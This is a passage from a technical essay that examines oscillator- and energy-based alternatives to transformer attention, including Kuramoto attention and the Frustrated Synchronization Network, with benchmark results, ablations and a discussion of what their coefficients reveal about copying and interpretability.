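The oscillator turns until it points along hᵢ, unless it starts in exactly the opposite direction. The attention weight on token j is then proportional to 1 + zᵢ · rⱼ, so the hardware doesn't need to compute an exponential.

The free oscillators do not affect one another, so each has a single stable resting point. The direction of that point is hᵢ divided by the length of hᵢ, and Pasqualetti and Guo used this formula directly in training. The motion matters for the hardware, but we can learn nothing about the computation from it that we can't learn from the formula.

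The readout spreads attention broadly. If 50 anchors are evenly spaced around a circle, even an anchor that points exactly the same way as the oscillator gets only 4% of the weight, twice the average. The model still matched softmax at recognising spoken keywords once both had position information, but it was worse at predicting text. On WikiText-2, its perplexity was 110.7 with two-dimensional oscillators and 102.6 with 32-dimensional ones, compared with 99.0 for softmax.

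One of their experiments also shows that attention weights can explain little. The model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject while ignoring another noun of the opposite grammatical number. The verb's attention weight on the subject exceeded its weight on the other noun by an average of 0.12 when the model chose correctly and 0.19 when it chose wrongly. Nearly all the errors involved "fish" or "deer", which look the same in the singular and the plural, so the model had attended to the right word but could not tell from it which verb form to use.

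### One matrix for matching and copying

The Energy Transformer gave all tokens a shared energy, which required an extra term that ordinary attention lacks. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* avoids this term by giving each token its own energy and holding the states it attends to fixed. For one head with QK matrix M, the energy of token i at state x is

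E(x) = −(1/β) log Σⱼ exp(β x · Mxⱼ), with j ≤ i

A gradient step of size 1 from xᵢ adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Mxⱼ, which is ordinary causal attention with M as the value matrix. M need not be symmetric. In practice, the design ties each head's value matrix to its key matrix and its output matrix to its query matrix, which halves the number of attention parameters.

Each plain gradient step lowers this energy, but the energy has no minimum because moving further in a suitable direction always lowers it more. There is therefore no resting state that could count as the retrieved memory.

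A tied head can still perform induction in an idealised setting, although the tie seems to rule this out because an induction head matches on one thing and copies another. Suppose the sequence is A B … A, and each state has three blocks (c, p, o) for the current token, the previous token and the prediction. In the idealised induction head, the QK matrix M turns (c, p, o) into (p, 0, 0). A tied head with this M would attend from the second A to B, but it would write B's previous token, A, which the second A already contains. If M instead turns (c, p, o) into (p, 0, c), the score becomes cᵢ · pⱼ + oᵢ · cⱼ. The second term is zero as long as the second A has no prediction yet, so the head still finds B, and it now also writes B into the prediction block.

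A tied head can therefore copy, provided that the attending token is empty in the directions where the copy is written. Once written, the prediction also affects the attention scores. In the text A B C A at β = 1, the head gives B 48% of its attention in the first step. If a second step starts from the updated state, with the other tokens held fixed, the share rises to 61% because the state now contains a partial prediction of B.

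The researchers, all at Microsoft, tested models with 86 to 256 million parameters. Tying the attention weights raised perplexity only slightly, and taking two steps per layer lowered it, in some cases below that of a standard Llama-style model with more parameters. Running an ordinary attention block twice did not help. More than two steps brought no consistent gain in language models. Models with tied feed-forward blocks predicted text less well than those with standard blocks, unless the researchers widened the tied blocks to restore the lost parameters.

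The energy led to a smaller layer that works, which is useful to engineers. However, the design also needed changes that do not follow from the energy. Good performance depended on adding a learned diagonal matrix to M, and the researchers replaced the usual rotary position encoding because rotation would make a token's value depend on which token attends to it. They did not examine what any head had learned. Anyone interpreting a head would have one matrix to study instead of two, but would still have to work out what that matrix matches and copies.

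### Kuramoto attention

In *Kuramoto Attention*, Nunley made synchronisation the attention update itself. Each token state is a list of phases, 176 of them in a model with a million parameters. Token t scores an earlier token u by how well their phases agree:

score = (τ/√k) Σⱼ qₜⱼ kᵤⱼ cos(θₜⱼ − θᵤⱼ + ωⱼ(t − u))

Here k is the number of phases and τ is a learned scale. The positive numbers qₜⱼ and kᵤⱼ, called gates, determine how much each phase counts, and they depend on the two tokens' states. A causal softmax turns the scores into weights Aₜᵤ. Each phase of token t then changes by an amount based on

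vₜⱼ Σᵤ Aₜᵤ sin(θᵤⱼ − θₜⱼ)

The sum pulls the token towards the attended tokens, as in the Kuramoto model, with attention weights as coupling strengths. When the gate vₜⱼ is negative, the token moves away from them. The rest of the layer is a limit on the step size and an ordinary feed-forward block.

Nunley calls the learned rates ωⱼ natural frequencies, but they appear only in the attention score, where they help determine which tokens attend to each other. They do not rotate the phases, so the model does not have the locking threshold of the original Kuramoto model.

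The table gives the average number of bits the models needed to encode each character of English Wikipedia (enwik8) or each byte of Python code (CodeParrot). Lower is better.

| Parameters | Text | Kuramoto attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | enwik8 | 1.637 | 1.616 |
| 5 million | enwik8 | 1.465 | 1.456 |
| 1 million | CodeParrot | 1.246 | 1.231 |
| 5 million | CodeParrot | 1.130 | 1.142 |

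The transformer was better at the smaller size. At the larger size, Kuramoto attention was better on code and about equal on Wikipedia, where one of its six training runs went badly and raised its average. Its median there was 1.449, compared with 1.452 for the transformer.

Nunley also measured synchronisation inside a trained model. The order parameter over all tokens fell with depth, so the phases spread out even though the update is built on attraction. The negative gates and the feed-forward block can both push phases apart, so an attractive force does not guarantee collapse.

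Nunley also reports that each token was synchronised with the tokens it attended to, based on an attention-weighted order parameter that stayed close to 1 in every layer. But this parameter would also be 1 if a token attended to only one token, even itself, whatever the tokens' phases were. Distinguishing synchronisation from sharply focused attention would require excluding each token's attention to itself and comparing heads that spread their attention equally widely.

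### Retrieval without continuation

Suppose a model reads A B C A and has to predict B. For simplicity, let each token have one phase, with A at 0° and B at 90°, and let the second A attend entirely to the first. The pull on the second A is sin(0° − 0°) = 0, so its phase does not change. In general, the pull shrinks to zero as the phases of the two tokens get closer, so a close match adds little information. Predicting B requires information about the token *after* the match.

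To see whether this matters in practice, Nunley sorted the characters of enwik8 by *copy depth*. If the text contains "coupled oscillators" and later "coupled osc", the last 11 characters repeat earlier ones, so the next prediction has a copy depth of at least 11. The second column of the table shows how many more bits per character Kuramoto attention needed than a fully trained transformer, and the third shows the same for Nunley's revised model, the Frustrated Synchronization Network (FSN). Negative numbers mean the model did better than the transformer.

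| Copy depth | Kuramoto attention | FSN |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 2–3 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 4–7 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| 8–15 | +0.05 | −0.12 |
| 16–23 | +0.42 | −0.10 |
| 24–32 | +0.08 | −0.14 |

Kuramoto attention did worst where copying would help most, as expected from the argument. But the 0.42 figure comes largely from a few long repeated passages. The loss was 1.28 bits at depth 17 and almost nothing at depth 21, and it ranged from 0.19 to 0.65 between training runs. These results are good evidence that the model sometimes fails badly at copying, but not that the failure grows steadily with the length of the match.

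Attraction may not be the only cause. Kuramoto attention compares each phase only with the same phase of the other token and moves it only towards that phase, whereas an induction head matches different parts of two states. Any transfer between different phases must go through the feed-forward block or, indirectly, through the gates. However, when Nunley replaced the value gate with a learned matrix that mixes phases, the model got worse by 0.25 bits per character, so mixing alone does not fix the problem.

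### Coupling to the next token

The FSN, which Nunley introduced in *Attention as Frustrated Synchronization*, keeps the same scores but also pulls token t towards the *successor* of each token it attends to. For one phase, and leaving out the gate, the main part of the update is

Σᵤ Aₜᵤ [a sin(θᵤ − θₜ + φ) + b sin(θᵤ₊₁ − θₜ)]

where a, b and φ are learned. The full model adds similar terms for two and three times the phase difference, known as higher harmonics. In the example, the second A still attends to the first, but the new term is sin(90° − 0°) = 1, so it moves towards B. This does not reveal future text, because the attended token comes before token t and its successor is at latest token t itself.

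The name comes from the Kuramoto–Sakaguchi model, in which a constant angle φ makes oscillators settle at an offset instead of agreeing. This angle is called *frustration*. Nunley points out that the successor term has the same form:

sin(θᵤ₊₁ − θₜ) = sin((θᵤ − θₜ) + (θᵤ₊₁ − θᵤ))

The step from the attended token to its successor acts as φ. This identity is correct, but it only adds and subtracts θᵤ. It would hold for any other token in place of the successor, so it does not explain why the successor is the right choice. The successor is right because the task is to predict what follows.

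With about a million parameters and 30 passes through the training text, the FSN reached 1.605 bits per character on enwik8, compared with 1.626 for the transformer. After 50 passes, the figures were 1.595 and 1.611. The FSN's advantage per character was much larger at copy depths of four or more than at lower ones. The FSN also did better at 2, 4 and 8 million parameters, though most of these sizes had only one or two training runs. Each pass took about three times as long as the transformer's.

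The transformer in this comparison, which has four layers with one attention head each, is weaker than it should be. Nunley describes it as the best configuration found in tuning, but the earlier paper on Kuramoto attention reports better ones on the same text, with the same number of passes and about the same number of parameters. A four-layer transformer with two heads reached 1.591, and a five-layer one with three heads reached 1.566, both better than the FSN's 1.595. The published advantage therefore holds only against one-head transformers, though more heads might help the FSN too, as they helped Kuramoto attention.

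Transformers with one head per layer are at a particular disadvantage in copying, because an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and that head takes up much of the layer's attention. The FSN has the link from each token to the next built in, much like the transformers in which Olsson and colleagues added previous-token information to the keys. The fairest comparison for the FSN would be a transformer whose values include the successor of each attended token. If that transformer did as well as the FSN, the shift by one position would explain the gain, rather than the oscillators.

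### Reading the trained coefficients

Nunley argues that a trained FSN layer can be read directly as a coupling function, which gives the pull on a token at each phase difference. One averages the learned coefficients over the phases and plots the resulting curve. For plain Kuramoto attention, the curve would be a sine.

In the trained model, all four layers pulled tokens towards the tokens they attended to. The curve describing this pull was closest to a sine in the deepest layer and more complicated in the early layers, which used more of the higher harmonics. In the last two layers, some of these harmonics became slightly negative, which means repulsion, but the pull towards the successor stayed strong throughout.

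Some of this was there before training. The successor term started with a strength of about 0.82 and the term for the attended token with 0.18. The frustration angles started close to zero, and in the trained model the offsets remained close to 0° or 180°. A strong successor term and small angles are therefore weak evidence about what the model learned. The changes with depth are better evidence, because every layer started with the same strengths.

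The curve also leaves out the value gate. A phase with an attractive coefficient moves away from the attended token when its gate is negative, and training produced both positive and negative gates. Each gate depends on all the phases of the token, so the coefficients alone don't determine whether one token attracts or repels another.

In an ablation, the model without the static frustration angles reached 1.603 bits per character, no worse than the full model's 1.605, and kept its advantage in copying. The coefficients that give the network its name are therefore unnecessary for its final performance, though they slightly sped up early training. Nunley's main text describes the ablated model as lacking the angles, but an appendix describes it as lacking all the harmonic terms. If the appendix is right, the model does not need most of the coefficients in the plotted curves.

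The successor term matters more to the argument, but there is little direct evidence for it. Removing it increased the loss by 0.076 bits per character in a single training run of only two passes through the text. That was the largest effect of any term Nunley removed from the FSN, and the improvement from Kuramoto attention to the FSN also suggests that the term helps. However, a model trained for longer might have learned to copy without it, as transformers do.

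### What a phase does not show

The feed-forward block is as hard to interpret in these models as in a transformer, and they depend on it. Removing it from Kuramoto attention increased the loss by 0.27 bits per character, far more than the difference between any two of the architectures. Nunley replaced the FSN's block with another set of oscillator equations, in which each phase responds to weighted averages of all the phases. This model reached 1.645, compared with 1.605 for the full FSN and 1.626 for the transformer.

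Part of the difference comes from information the oscillator description omits. Phases of 10° and 370° point in the same direction, so they have the same effect on attention. But the model does not reset a phase after a full turn, and the feed-forward block receives the raw number, so its output can depend on the number of turns, which can store extra information. When Nunley restricted the block to inputs that ignore full turns, the loss rose by 0.018 bits per character in a two-pass test, so someone who looked only at the oscillators' directions would miss information the model uses.

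### Does naming a coefficient explain a prediction?

The coefficients of a trained FSN are the same for every text. They can show that a layer generally pulls tokens towards the successors of the tokens they attend to, but explaining a single prediction also requires knowing which earlier token received the attention, which of its phases the gates let through, and what the feed-forward blocks did with the result. Circuit analysts ask nearly the same questions about a transformer.

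The FSN does have an advantage on the test of location. Researchers had to discover which heads in a transformer link a token to its successor, but in the FSN they know in advance which term can carry information from the next token. They could therefore keep the attention weights of a trained model fixed and replace the successor of the attended token with a different character. If the successor term does the copying, the prediction should change to the new character. Setting b to zero in one layer at a time should also harm predictions with a high copy depth and leave the others almost unchanged. Either experiment would provide better evidence of how the model makes its predictions than the plotted curves do.

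This advantage is limited because engineers can build in only what they already understand. Nunley could add the successor link because the need to continue a repeated passage was already well known. Claude 3.5 Haiku has heads that match rhymes or detect a mismatch between two countries, and no term in the synchronisation literature corresponds to these. A larger FSN would presumably have to learn such computations in its gates and feed-forward blocks. The existing models have at most 8 million parameters and process text as single characters, so they are too limited to show whether it would.

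### Lessons for ordinary transformers

A model built from oscillators can work well even if ordinary transformers work differently. Nunley built Kuramoto attention by taking literally the idea that attention synchronises tokens. The model was weakest at copying, which transformers do with induction heads, and this shows a limit of the analogy. It also agrees with the evidence from circuits that matching a token and using what followed it are separate operations.

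The energy-based design suggests a more direct check, because heads that take steps down this kind of energy would have value matrices that resemble their QK matrices. Researchers could measure this similarity in every head of an ordinary trained model and compare it with the similarity between random matrices of the same rank. The idealised induction head would score zero, because its QK and value matrices have no non-zero entries in the same positions. Heads with high scores would be the best places to look for Hopfield retrieval, and researchers could then test whether several of them in successive layers move a token towards the same key.
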